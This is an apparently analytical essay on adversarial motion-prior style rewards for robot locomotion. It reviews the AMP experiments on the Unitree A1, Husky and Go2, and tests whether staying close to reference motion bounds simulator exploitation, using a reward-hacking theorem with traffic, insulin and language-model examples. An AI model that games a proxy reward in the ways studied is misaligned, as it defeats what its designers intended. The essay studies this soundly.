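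The argument carries over to robots only loosely. An image generator learns from the gradient of the discriminator, while a policy in AMP learns only from the reward, because the physics simulator is between the two networks. The policy needs a reward that distinguishes a bad movement from a slightly better one. Li and colleagues describe how this can fail early in training, when the policy's movements are so poor that the discriminator confidently classifies all of them correctly and the reward gives no direction for improvement.

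The last term is the gradient penalty, with $w^{\text{gp}} = 10$. If $D$ slopes upwards at a recorded transition, a slightly different, unrecorded transition gets a higher score, and the policy may move past the data towards it. Penalizing the slope flattens $D$ around the recorded transitions. Of the components removed in the AMP paper's tests, this penalty was the most important.

The style reward converts the discriminator's output into a number between 0 and 1:

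$$r^s = \max\left[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D - 1)^2\right]$$

An output of 1 gives the full reward, 0 gives 0.75, and −1 or lower gives none. Outputs above 1, the target for real transitions, also reduce the reward. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026), which trains a humanoid to dodge obstacles, uses the same reward with four discriminators, one each for dodging left, right, forwards and backwards. The desired escape direction determines which one scores the robot. With a single discriminator, a leftward dodge could earn the full style reward when the robot should go right.

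One round of training goes as follows.

1. Start each episode from a random state in the reference clips and run the current policy. End the episode early if any part of the body other than the feet touches the ground, except in tasks such as rolling or getting up.
2. Pass every transition through the discriminator, compute its style reward and add the task reward.
3. Store the episodes in a replay buffer, which also holds data from earlier rounds.
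4. Update the discriminator several times. Each update uses 256 transitions from the clips and 256 from the buffer.
5. Update the policy on the newest episodes with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update.

The replay buffer keeps the discriminator from overfitting to the policy's most recent behavior. It holds 100,000 entries, presumably transitions. Each round collects 4,096 samples, so the buffer would cover about the last 24 rounds. Training one policy took 100 to 300 million samples, or roughly 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores.

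The reward also changes during training, whereas a hand-designed term changes only if an engineer schedules it. A clumsy step may receive a fairly high reward early on, when the discriminator is still crude, and a much lower one once the discriminator has been trained on many such steps.

### What the ideal discriminator pays for

It is possible to work out what this procedure rewards when the discriminator is as good as it can be. Take one particular transition $x$. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be how common it is in the reference motion and $p_{\text{agent}}$ how common it is in the policy's behaviour. Leaving out the gradient penalty, its contribution to the loss is

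$$p_{\text{ref}}\,(D-1)^2 + p_{\text{agent}}\,(D+1)^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives $p_{\text{ref}}(D-1) + p_{\text{agent}}(D+1) = 0$, and therefore

$$D^* = \frac{p_{\text{ref}} - p_{\text{agent}}}{p_{\text{ref}} + p_{\text{agent}}}$$

This is a special case of a formula in Mao and colleagues, who allow any pair of targets. Putting $D^*$ into the style reward simplifies it to

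$$r^s = 1 - \left(\frac{p_{\text{agent}}}{p_{\text{ref}} + p_{\text{agent}}}\right)^2$$

If we pool equal amounts of reference and policy data, the fraction in brackets is the share of a given transition's copies that came from the policy.

| How common the transition is in the reference | Policy's share | $D^*$ | Style reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as common as in the policy's motion | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.9375 |
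| Equally common | 1/2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A third as common | 3/4 | −0.5 | 0.4375 |
| Absent | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose a robot dog is learning to trot. If a particular forward swing of the front leg makes up 3% of the recorded transitions but 1% of the robot's, each such swing earns 0.9375. This encourages the robot to make the swing more often, and as it does, the reward falls towards 0.75. A rapid shuffle of the feet that the recorded dog never made earns nothing.

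If the robot's motion matches the reference perfectly, every transition earns 0.75. A discriminator too weak to distinguish a poor imitation from the reference could also produce rewards near 0.75, so a logged style reward is not an absolute measure of naturalness.

The AMP paper says that the least-squares objective minimizes the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence between the two distributions, and cites Mao and colleagues for the proof. Their proof covers a generator that aims for an output of 0, and the divergence it yields compares $p_{\text{ref}} + p_{\text{agent}}$ with $2p_{\text{agent}}$. AMP's reward peaks at an output of 1, so the proof does not apply as it stands. The reward still has the right optimum. With the ideal discriminator, the policy's average style reward is

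$$1 - \int \frac{p_{\text{agent}}^3}{(p_{\text{ref}} + p_{\text{agent}})^2}\,dx$$

By Jensen's inequality this cannot exceed 0.75, and it reaches 0.75 only when the two distributions are identical.

That optimum is for the style reward alone. With both weights at 0.5, a perfect imitation earns 0.375 per step from style, so a policy that abandons the reference motion loses at most 0.375 per step. If abandoning it raises the task reward by more than 0.75 per step before weighting, the total reward increases. The style reward is also bounded, whereas a squared penalty on joint acceleration keeps growing as the shaking gets worse. Once a movement is so far from the clips that its style reward is zero, making it more violent doesn't lower the style reward any further.

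Real datasets are also too small for the ideal discriminator. The largest dataset in the AMP paper lasts 434 seconds, or about 13,000 transitions at the policy's rate of 30 per second. The clip of a trotting dog lasts 0.52 seconds, or about 16 transitions. No simulated character will reproduce any of these transitions exactly, so a discriminator that was perfect on the recorded samples would score everything the policy did as −1 and give it zero reward. Ho and Ermon found the same problem with exact matching.

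AMP learns anyway because a neural network gives similar scores to similar inputs, and the gradient penalty strengthens this effect by keeping scores flat around the recorded transitions. The robot therefore also earns reward for transitions close to the recorded ones. How close they must be depends on the network, the choice of features and the strength of the penalty. Premise 1 would need that distance to depend on where the simulator is accurate, but nothing in the procedure ensures this.

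### Twenty motions, with and without a tracking reward

To see how closely AMP can imitate a clip, Peng and colleagues trained policies on the style reward alone, each on a single clip. They compared the results with DeepMimic-style tracking on 20 motions, with 14 for a humanoid, four for a dog and two for a Tyrannosaurus. They measured pose error, the average distance in metres between each joint and its position in the clip, relative to the pelvis. AMP doesn't keep the policy in time with the clip, so they first stretched or compressed time to align the two motions as closely as possible.

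| Motion | Error with tracking (m) | Error with AMP (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walk | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Humanoid run | 0.028 | 0.075 |
| Humanoid back-flip | 0.076 | 0.150 |
| Humanoid spin | 0.063 | 0.047 |
| Humanoid side-flip | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Dog pace | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| Dog trot | 0.019 | 0.026 |
| Tyrannosaurus turn | 0.098 | 0.284 |

Tracking had the lower error on 18 of the 20 motions, and AMP had the lower error on the other two, the humanoid's spin and side-flip. Across all 20, AMP's error was typically about 40% larger. Each figure is an average of three training runs. On the spin, the tracking results varied between runs by more than the gap between the methods, so AMP's lower error there is weak evidence. The difference is well under a centimetre for the dog's pace and trot, the gaits most relevant to a four-legged robot.

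One learned reward, with the same settings for every motion, came fairly close to a tracking reward with eight hand-chosen constants. *A GAN-Like Approach for Physics-Based Imitation Learning and Interactive Character Control* (2021) reports that a separately developed method achieved imitation comparable to the best tracking methods, without designing or tuning a reward function. AMP still requires someone to choose settings, including the features, the gradient penalty and the rule for ending episodes, as well as the two reward weights when there is a task.

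The comparison provides little evidence about the penalties that robot engineers use. It did not test AMP against terms for torque, abrupt changes of target or hard contacts, and it took place only in the training simulator. The error measures only positions, not the demands on the motors. It therefore remains unclear whether a learned reward can replace the thirteen style terms listed for the robot dog.

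When Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stricter error measure that included the pelvis's position in the world, AMP did much worse. On the walk, its error was 0.132 m, against 0.009 m for DeepMimic. Much of that gap probably comes from drift, since AMP gives no reward for being at a particular place at a particular time. AMP had the lower error on a few motions, such as the cartwheel, where it scored 0.076 m against 0.144 m. The researchers had switched off a common tracking aid, which ends an episode once the pose strays too far from the clip. Without it, DeepMimic got stuck in half of its training runs on the cartwheel and the backflip. AMP cannot use that aid because it does not compare the pose with a particular frame of the clip.

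*MimicKit* (Peng, 2025), a software library from AMP's first author, therefore recommends tracking when a motion must be reproduced precisely, and AMP when the character must adapt and combine motions for a new task. But the benefit of that freedom can be small. When Zhang and colleagues added commands for speed and direction, the velocity error while walking was 0.37 m/s for AMP and 0.41 m/s for DeepMimic.

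The adversarial differential discriminator (ADD) is another kind of learned reward. It still compares the character with the reference frame for the same moment, but it learns how to combine the errors. Its discriminator receives a list of the differences between the two, and its only positive example is a list of zeros, meaning a perfect match. On the walk, ADD equalled DeepMimic's tracking error of 0.009 m. On the run, its error was 0.165 m, compared with DeepMimic's 0.013 m, because it had trouble keeping the pelvis in the right place.

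ADD does not need recorded motion, so Zhang and colleagues also tested it on an ordinary reward for a legged robot. They took the 12 objectives in a widely used framework for training a simulated Unitree Go1 to walk, and replaced the hand-tuned weights with the discriminator. Over five training runs, the robot followed speed commands slightly less well than with the hand-tuned reward, but it rolled and pitched less and its joints accelerated less. It also lifted its feet higher and took longer strides, whereas the robot trained with the hand-tuned reward jittered and shuffled. Some of the reduction in tuning that researchers credit to reference motion may therefore come from learning the weights. An engineer still had to define good walking by supplying all 12 objectives and the ideal value of each.

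## The robot dog experiment of 2022

Escontrela and colleagues compared three ways of training the Unitree A1 to follow joystick commands: with a learned style reward, with thirteen hand-designed style terms, and with no style reward.

### One task, three rewards

All three policies had to follow randomly drawn commands for forward speed, for sideways speed up to 0.3 m/s, and for turning at up to a quarter turn per second. The task-only policy earned reward for nothing else. The hand-designed policy also had the thirteen terms listed earlier. The AMP policy trained on

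$$r = 0.35\,r^g + 0.65\,r^s$$

with a style reward $r^s$ learned from 4.5 seconds of German Shepherd motion. At the policy's rate of 30 steps per second, that is only about 135 transitions. The recording contains positions but no velocities, so the researchers computed the joint and body velocities from the differences between successive frames.

Training used 5,280 simulated robots at once. In each round, every robot took 24 time steps, less than a second of walking, and the policy and discriminator were then trained on the pooled data for five passes. Training for 4 billion steps, or about 4.2 years of simulated experience, took 16 hours on one graphics processor. Rudin and colleagues needed about 147 million steps to train ANYmal for stairs and slopes with a hand-designed reward. The learned reward may therefore save an engineer's time but require more computing, although nobody reported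 whether the A1 could have learned with fewer steps.

### Speed and energy

To compare efficiency, Escontrela and colleagues used the mechanical cost of transport,

$$\text{COT} = \frac{\sum_{\text{motors}} \left[\tau\dot\theta\right]^+}{W\,\|v\|}$$

where $\tau$ is a motor's torque, $\dot\theta$ its speed, $W$ the robot's weight and $v$ its velocity. The plus sign means that only positive power counts, so a motor gets no credit for energy it absorbs while braking. At a cost of 1, moving one metre takes as much mechanical work as lifting the robot by one metre.

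These are the results in simulation:

| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed reached, AMP | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Speed reached, hand-designed | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Speed reached, task only | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Cost of transport, AMP | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Cost of transport, hand-designed | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Cost of transport, task only | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |

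The paper's text puts the top of the hand-designed range at 1.65, where its table has 1.54. The difference doesn't affect the ranking.

The AMP policy ran 4 to 10% below the commanded speeds, and the hand-designed policy ran 2.5 to 10% above them. Both had an average error of 0.06 m/s across the four speeds. The task-only policy's error was never more than 0.02 m/s, and it was the most accurate at all but the lowest speed. So the style reward reduced accuracy somewhat compared with no style reward, but not compared with the penalties it was supposed to replace.

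AMP's cost of transport was 21 to 32% below that of the hand-designed policy. AMP's slightly lower speeds don't explain this, because the hand-designed policy's cost of transport hardly changed between 0.88 and 1.67 m/s. Escontrela and colleagues attribute the saving to the efficient gait that evolution gave the dog. If they are right, the saving comes from the data as much as from the algorithm.

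The researchers also credit changes of gait for the robot's low energy use. When they raised the real robot's commanded speed from 1 to 2 m/s, it switched from a pace, in which the two legs on one side swing together, to a canter with a flight phase, when all four feet are off the ground. At 1.7 m/s it trotted. Animals save energy by changing gait this way, but the experiment did not show that the robot does. Showing that would require making it pace at 2 m/s and comparing its energy use with that of the canter.

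The task-only policy's high cost of transport came from shaking its legs. The A1 has a mass of about 12 kg, so the table implies that this policy's motors put out roughly 690 watts at the lowest speed and 980 watts at the highest, compared with about 45 and 200 watts for AMP. The task-only robot's speed almost quadrupled while its power rose by only about 40%, which suggests that most of the power had little to do with moving the body forward. Its cost of transport falls at higher speeds mainly because the robot covers more ground with the same amount of shaking.

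### Why vibration stops paying

The vibrating policy tracked commands well, so the AMP policy must have had a reason not to vibrate too. The reward weights supply one.

Take the 1.2 m/s command. If we put the average speeds into the task reward, AMP earns $e^{-0.09} \approx 0.914$ of the velocity part and the vibrating policy earns $e^{-0.02} \approx 0.980$. The paper doesn't state the weight on this part for AMP, but the hand-designed baseline uses 1. With that value, switching to vibration gains

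$$0.35 \times (0.980 - 0.914) \approx 0.02$$

per step. Against this, a policy that loses a full style reward gives up 0.65 per step. A more realistic figure is 0.49, because even a perfect imitation earns a style reward of only 0.75. Even then the loss is about 21 times the gain.

The average speeds understate the tracking error, because the reward depends on the velocity at each step and a trotting or cantering body speeds up and slows down within every stride. AMP therefore probably earned less than 0.914. This can't reverse the conclusion, because with a weight of 1, even going from no velocity reward to a perfect one adds only 0.35 per step, less than 0.49.

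This assumes the vibration is obvious enough to lose the whole style reward, which a slight tremor on top of a dog-like trot might not be. To cancel a gain of 0.02 per step, the style reward only has to fall from 0.75 to about 0.71, which happens when the discriminator's output drops from 0 to about −0.07. If the tremor lowers the output by less than that, the lost style reward won't cancel the gain. The arithmetic therefore explains why violent shaking disappeared, but subtler faults could remain.

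### Whether the vibration exploited the simulator

Escontrela and colleagues write that the task-only policy "learns to exploit inaccurate simulator dynamics". They never ran it on the robot because the motion was too violent. They also do not report rerunning the policy in a corrected simulator, so it is an inference that the policy depends on a simulator error.

A physically possible motion can still be dangerous. A robot that hammers its feet on the floor might really travel at 1.2 m/s until its motors burn out. In that case the reward was under-specified, and a more accurate simulator would not have removed the behaviour. But a 12 kg robot that needs 690 watts to move at 0.4 m/s is probably exploiting simulated motors that respond faster and more forcefully than real ones. Replaying the motion in simulation with torque limits that tighten as the motors speed up would have tested this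 without risking the hardware.

In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained the same robot, the A1, in RaiSim, whereas Escontrela and colleagues used Isaac Gym. When Fu and colleagues removed the energy penalty from their reward, all their policies tapped their feet at high frequency. Because the tapping appeared in both simulators, a bug in one physics engine is an unlikely cause. But both simulators may have modelled the motors as more capable than they are, or the tapping may be a way to move that works on a real robot, so the cause could still be either simulator exploitation or a bad reward. Fu and colleagues say that such gaits do not transfer to hardware and can burn out the motors, but like Escontrela and colleagues, they report no hardware run of the tapping policies.

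### What the robot trials can show

The AMP policy walked on the real A1. It followed sinusoidal speed and turning-rate commands and steered through a course with sharp turns, although the dog clips contain no motion at those speeds. This is good evidence that 4.5 seconds of data can be enough to train a controllable robot, and that the policy can depart from its clips when the task requires it.

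The experiment is weaker evidence that the style reward caused the transfer. In the sine-wave comparison, Escontrela and colleagues say the task-only policy was the only one they kept in simulation, which implies that the hand-designed policy also ran on the robot. Both kinds of shaping apparently transferred, but without a robot test of the task-only policy, the experiment can't show that shaping was necessary. The robot results are also qualitative, with no count of falls and no table comparing simulated and real performance.

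Domain randomization, PD control and starting episodes from poses in the dog clips could also have contributed, and the researchers did not test the effect of removing any of them. They also don't say whether the two comparison policies started from the dog's poses. If those policies started from standing, part of the difference in gait could come from the starting poses rather than the style reward. The researchers don't report how many training runs are behind each result, so it is hard to say how much of the efficiency gap would remain with new random seeds.

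### A single hand-designed opponent

The result depends heavily on the quality of the one reward that AMP was compared with. That reward gave the policy little reason to save energy. If each of the twelve joints applies 10 newton-metres, the sum of the squared torques is 1,200. With a weight of 0.00001, the torque penalty is 0.012 per step, compared with a reward of 1.5 for perfect tracking. An engineer who cared about the cost of transport would have raised that weight, but the paper does not report any test of a higher one.

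The baseline came from Rudin and colleagues, who weren't aiming for efficiency either. They describe their rewards as relatively simple and say they wanted fast training rather than the best possible policy. They worked mainly with ANYmal and trained the A1 only in simulation.

Fu and colleagues had already tried something between thirteen style terms and none. Their reward pays for walking straight at a target speed, adds a bonus for staying up, and subtracts one measure of effort:

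$$r_{\text{energy}} = -\tau^\top\dot q$$

where $\dot q$ holds the joint speeds. Their policies walked at 0.375 m/s, trotted at 0.9 m/s and bounced at 1.5 m/s without any reference motion. During training, the usual penalties for torque, changes in torque, foot slip, joint speed and large actions all fell, although none of them was in the reward. The policies then worked on a real A1, which averaged 0.40, 0.91 and 1.71 m/s over three trials at each target speed.

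In simulation, these policies used 30.7, 41.2 and 90.7 units of energy per metre. If the units are joules, the cost of transport is about 0.26, 0.35 and 0.77, lower than any value AMP achieved. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because Fu and colleagues let braking offset positive work and used a different simulator. Still, they make it doubtful that AMP would have beaten a hand-designed reward aimed at reducing energy use. Escontrela and colleagues' project page shows an "informal race" between the two controllers but gives no measurements.

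The single penalty was not enough on its own. When Fu and colleagues trained on flat ground instead of bumpy terrain, all ten attempts produced tilted, unstable gaits. Each target speed also needed its own policy. A single policy trained from scratch for all speeds learned only a walk and a trot, so they had to train it partly by copying the three single-speed policies. Transfer to the real robot relied on a separate network that estimated properties such as friction and payload from the robot's recent motion.

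The approach may not work on every robot either. *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) reports that an energy reward alone did not regularize the Unitree Go1, probably because that robot is light for the power of its motors. The method also needed a fixed set of auxiliary terms. A single energy term is therefore a serious alternative to the style reward on the A1, but not a general replacement for the longer list of hand-designed reward terms.

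### A repeat with the ranking reversed

The closest thing to a replication found the opposite result on energy. In *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards*, Wang, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) retargeted 4.5 seconds of dog motion from the same source to a simulated Husky v.2, a four-legged robot with propellers at its knees. They compared the same form of style reward with a hand-designed reward that has eleven style terms.

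On flat ground, AMP's cost of transport was 1.63 at 1 m/s, 1.22 at 1.5 m/s and 1.06 at 2 m/s, compared with 1.08, 0.89 and 0.83 for the hand-designed policy. AMP's figures were 28 to 51% higher, whereas on the A1 they had been 21 to 32% lower. On rough ground, AMP's cost of transport was also higher at every speed. Wang and colleagues then added a bonus for leg postures that absorb impacts well. This lowered AMP's cost of transport on flat ground to between 1.03 and 1.33, still above that of the hand-designed policy without the bonus.

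The reversal doesn't refute the A1 result. Husky has a different build, with sixteen joints of which only twelve have motors, and a dog's gait may suit it badly. The cost formula lacks the restriction to positive power. The hand-designed policy also received the body's velocities as inputs, while the AMP policy did not, which could have made the task harder for AMP. There was no hardware test. Still, if dog motion were reliably efficient, the energy saving should have carried over better to a different robot. It is safer to treat the saving as specific to one robot and one baseline.

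### Penalties that stay switched on

The reward in Escontrela and colleagues' paper has no hand-designed style terms. Their released code is a modified version of Rudin and colleagues' legged_gym, according to the project description on the software index Ecosyste.ms. legged_gym includes a full set of hand-designed penalties, each with its own weight. Confirming that the AMP policy used none of them requires checking those weights in the code, since even one small penalty could matter a good deal.

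Other researchers have sometimes kept the penalties when they adopted AMP. *MPC-Injection* (2026), a study of ways to steer a policy towards the behaviour of an existing controller, includes an AMP baseline for a quadruped that combines the style reward with task rewards and a penalty. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) nevertheless make the stronger claim in *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, crediting AMP with animal-like locomotion "without manually designed complex objective functions". They also note that collecting animal motion across varied terrain is difficult and expensive. The 4.5-second figure is for clips recorded on flat ground, so it is a poor guide to how much data a robot would need for stairs or logs.

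In *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, Peri, Perincherry and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a small torque penalty on a physical Unitree Go2. They trained the robot with AMP, using motion recorded from its own factory controller. They kept four hand-designed penalties and bonuses in the reward, for vertical motion, rolling and pitching, tilt, and the time each foot spends in the air. One policy also had a torque penalty with a weight of 0.0002, and another did not.

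The policies with and without the torque penalty performed similarly in simulation. On the real robot, the policy with the penalty walked, but the one without it made large jumps and failed to complete a walk of 12 feet (3.7 m), so the researchers left it out of the measurements. Good performance in simulation followed by failure on hardware is typical of simulator exploitation, and here it happened even with a style reward. An unsuitable reference motion can't explain the failure, because the same robot had produced that motion.

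The imitation also did not preserve the factory controller's efficiency. Even with the torque penalty, the AMP policy drew about 27% more current than the factory controller when walking on concrete and about 9% more on the laboratory floor, although the 9% difference is within the measurement spread. On grass, it drew slightly less.

But the style reward had much less influence on the Go2 than on the A1. One way to measure this influence is to divide the style reward for perfect imitation by the largest possible task reward.

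| Study | Robot | Style relative to task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escontrela and colleagues | A1 | 93% | Cheaper than hand-designed in simulation; walked on hardware |
| Wang and colleagues | Husky v.2, simulated | 38% | More expensive than hand-designed |
| Peri and colleagues | Go2 | 12% | Failed on hardware without a torque penalty |

The A1 figure assumes weights of 1 and 0.5 inside the task reward, as in the hand-designed baseline. The results get worse as the share falls, which fits the reward arithmetic above, since a Go2 policy would lose little reward by abandoning the reference motion. But the three studies also differ in robot, data and discriminator inputs, so the pattern is only suggestive. A proper test would vary the style weight on a single robot, with every penalty switched off, and try each policy on hardware.

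## Whether staying close to reference motion rules out exploitation

The Go2 policy that jumped about on the real robot had only a weak style reward, so its failure doesn't show whether a stronger one would have prevented exploitation. The best theoretical reason to expect that it would comes from outside robotics. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies learners that optimize a proxy reward, which only approximates the true reward their designers care about. It proves that a penalty for straying from known behaviour can limit the damage.

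### A bound on the damage

The proof starts from a base policy, an existing way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. A reward $\tilde R$ is a correlated proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two have a positive correlation $r$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

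For example, average speed is a correlated proxy for short commutes, because both are good when ordinary traffic flows. In a traffic simulator, automated cars trained to maximize average speed learned to stop on the on-ramp. Traffic on the highway stayed fast, but the cars stuck behind them never arrived.

Let $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ be the occupancy measures of a new policy $\pi$ and of the base policy, each scaled to sum to 1. Let $u$ be the rise in average true reward from the base policy to $\pi$, counted in standard deviations of the true reward under the base policy, and $\tilde u$ the same quantity for the proxy. Then

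$$u \;\ge\; \frac{\tilde u - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

where the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}} - 1$ over what the new policy does.

To prove this, let $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ be the true and proxy rewards, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward, $\tilde Z - rZ$, has variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the base policy to $\pi$ can raise the average of that part by at most the square root in the formula. Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

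Suppose $r = 0.9$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, so what the policy does is, on average, twice as common under it as under the base policy. If the policy raises the proxy by 0.8 standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least 0.40 standard deviations. At $\chi^2 = 4$, the same proxy gain does not guarantee any rise in the true reward.

The theorem applies only if the policy never does anything that the base policy never does. It also doesn't guarantee that improvement is possible. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a better policy exists but the right-hand side can't rise above zero.

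They also proved that penalties on action distributions, which compare what two policies do in the same state, can't give this kind of guarantee. Giving slightly less insulin is a small change in any one state, but over time it can take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The occupancy measure includes glucose levels, so a penalty on it also accounts for this change.

### Traffic, lockdowns and insulin

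Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty in a toy gridworld and four realistic environments. Besides traffic, the realistic environments included a pandemic simulator whose proxy reward omits the political consequences of lockdowns and an insulin simulator whose proxy reward prioritizes the price of insulin. In the fourth, they trained a language model with a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. Each response in that environment counts as a single action, so the two kinds of penalty are equivalent there.

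The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the chi-squared version of each penalty. Higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
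| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | equivalent |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than its base policy. The penalty on occupancy made every policy do better than its base, and it brought the insulin policy close to one trained directly on the true reward (−43.4).

These results are for the best penalty strength, which the researchers chose by looking at the true reward. Doing the same for a robot would require hardware trials. The choice matters. In the traffic simulator, cutting the occupancy penalty to a quarter of its best strength lowered the score to −54.35, almost as bad as having no penalty.

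### From wrong rewards to wrong physics

We could apply the theorem to style rewards by treating success in simulation as the proxy, success on the robot as the true reward, and the reference motion as the base policy. This would give a weaker form of premise 1: a policy that stayed close enough to the reference motion, and still did well enough in simulation, could not do worse on the robot than the reference motion itself.

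The mapping fails first because the theorem concerns one environment with two rewards, whereas a robot has one reward and two environments. The same policy visits different states in simulation and on the floor. A standard identity shows what a translation would need. Let $P$ be the simulator's physics, $P^*$ the real physics, and $V^\pi(s)$ the discounted reward that the policy would collect on the real robot from state $s$ onwards. Then

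$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P^*}V^\pi(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}V^\pi(s')\big)\Big]$$

with $\mu_\pi$ measured in simulation. The bracket takes the place of the true reward: it is the ordinary reward plus a correction for how much better or worse the real next state would be. But the correction contains $V^\pi$, so it changes whenever the policy changes. The theorem needs one fixed true reward for both policies.

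The second difficulty is that the reference motion does not provide a base policy. A German Shepherd's trot reflects the physics of the dog's body and is not a policy for the A1, so nobody can run it on the robot to measure the correlation $r$ between simulated and real reward. Maloney and colleagues had something like that measurement for their robotic fish because they had fitted the fluid model within the permitted frequency band.

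The recording also has no actions. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for states alone if both rewards depend only on the state. But simulator errors often depend on the action. For example, a simulated motor can follow a jump in its target that a real one could not. In their experiments with state-only penalties, the pandemic policy improved to −10.68, but the traffic policy scored −2.18, barely better than its base policy.

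The final condition is that the policy never does anything new. A clip contains finitely many transitions, so almost any movement the robot makes is absent from it, and the divergence is infinite. AMP avoids this in practice because a neural network gives similar scores to similar transitions, but the theorem doesn't cover that kind of closeness. Even with some tolerance, a robot dog trained on clips with no clear example of walking backwards breaks the condition when it obeys a command to do so.

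A controller that already works on the robot would make a much better base policy. Its motion obeys real physics, and an engineer can record its actions. Running it both in simulation and on the robot would also give an estimate of how well simulated reward predicts real reward. The Go2's reference motion came from such a controller, but a style reward that scores only motion doesn't use the recorded actions.

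### A penalty with a ceiling

AMP's penalty also has a different shape from the one in the theorem. To optimize their bound, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a term proportional to $x = p_{\text{agent}}/p_{\text{ref}}$ from the reward at each step, and they too estimate this ratio with a discriminator. With an ideal discriminator, AMP's style reward is $1 - (x/(1+x))^2$, as derived earlier, so its penalty never exceeds 1, however large $x$ becomes.

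| How much more common the transition is in the policy's motion ($x$) | Theorem's penalty, up to a constant factor | Style reward withheld by AMP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.98 |

An increase from 10 to 100 multiplies the theorem's penalty by ten but adds only 0.15 to AMP's. A large enough task reward can therefore outweigh the style reward.

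An engineer can prevent complete abandonment if the task reward has a ceiling too. Perfect imitation earns $0.75\,w^s$ per step, and a policy that ignores the reference motion earns at most $w^g r^g_{\max}$. As long as both stay upright equally long, abandonment can't pay if

$$w^s > \tfrac{4}{3}\, w^g\, r^g_{\max}$$

This is equivalent to requiring more than 100% in the earlier comparison of style and task rewards, which none of the three robots reached. Even above that threshold, a small departure from the reference increases total reward if it adds more task reward than it loses in style reward.

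A capped penalty can still prevent exploitation when exploitation yields little extra reward. Laidlaw and colleagues capped their penalty to keep training stable. In the traffic simulator, the cap was 50,000 times the standard deviation of the proxy reward, so it can hardly have mattered. In the pandemic simulator, it was only 1.25 times the standard deviation, and the penalty still prevented reward hacking. But an engineer can't know beforehand how much extra reward an undiscovered simulator error will yield.

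Staying close to reference motion therefore does not guarantee that a policy will avoid exploitation, as Premise 1 requires. The style reward only discourages exploitation that both visibly changes the movement and gains less reward than the policy loses in style reward.

Some newer methods replace the fixed weights, but most do so to protect task performance. *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) maximizes style while keeping the task return above a set fraction of the best value seen so far. The first such value comes from a policy trained on the task reward alone. If that policy exploits the simulator, the policy trained for style has to approach its inflated score. *ConTrack* (2026), a method for robot hands, similarly raises the task weight whenever the task return falls too low.

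Premise 1 requires the opposite priority, with the task reward counting only while the motion stays close to the reference. *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment* (2026) does something similar for policies trained on recorded data. It scales the task signal according to the style signal, because adding the two can let the task dominate.

### Two divergences with one name

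The theorem does not apply directly to AMP, even though the AMP paper says that its objective minimizes the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence. The proof by Mao and colleagues requires the generator to be trained toward a discriminator output of 0, halfway between the discriminator's two targets, whereas AMP trains its policy toward an output of 1.

Making AMP's policy aim for 0 would still not give the theorem's divergence. The two are

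$$\int \frac{(p_{\text{agent}}-p_{\text{ref}})^2}{p_{\text{ref}}+p_{\text{agent}}}\,dx \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int \frac{(p_{\text{agent}}-p_{\text{ref}})^2}{p_{\text{ref}}}\,dx$$

with Mao and colleagues' on the left and Laidlaw and colleagues' on the right. Only the denominators differ, but the left one never exceeds 2, while the right one has no upper limit. Mao, Li and colleagues (2017), in *On the Effectiveness of Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*, later found that a generator produced better images when it aimed for the halfway value than when it aimed for the target for real images. Better images are no evidence of a stronger barrier against exploitation, since the divergence remains bounded.

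The lack of an upper limit matters most for brief, extreme departures. Suppose a policy spends 1% of its time on a trick that makes up one millionth of the reference motion, and otherwise imitates it perfectly. The theorem's divergence is then about 100, enough to cancel a proxy gain of more than four standard deviations at $r = 0.9$. AMP's average style reward, by contrast, drops by about 0.005.

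### Clips that no robot could follow

Even the original theorem only compares a policy with its base policy. If the robot could not perform the reference motion in the first place, doing at least as well as the base policy would mean little.

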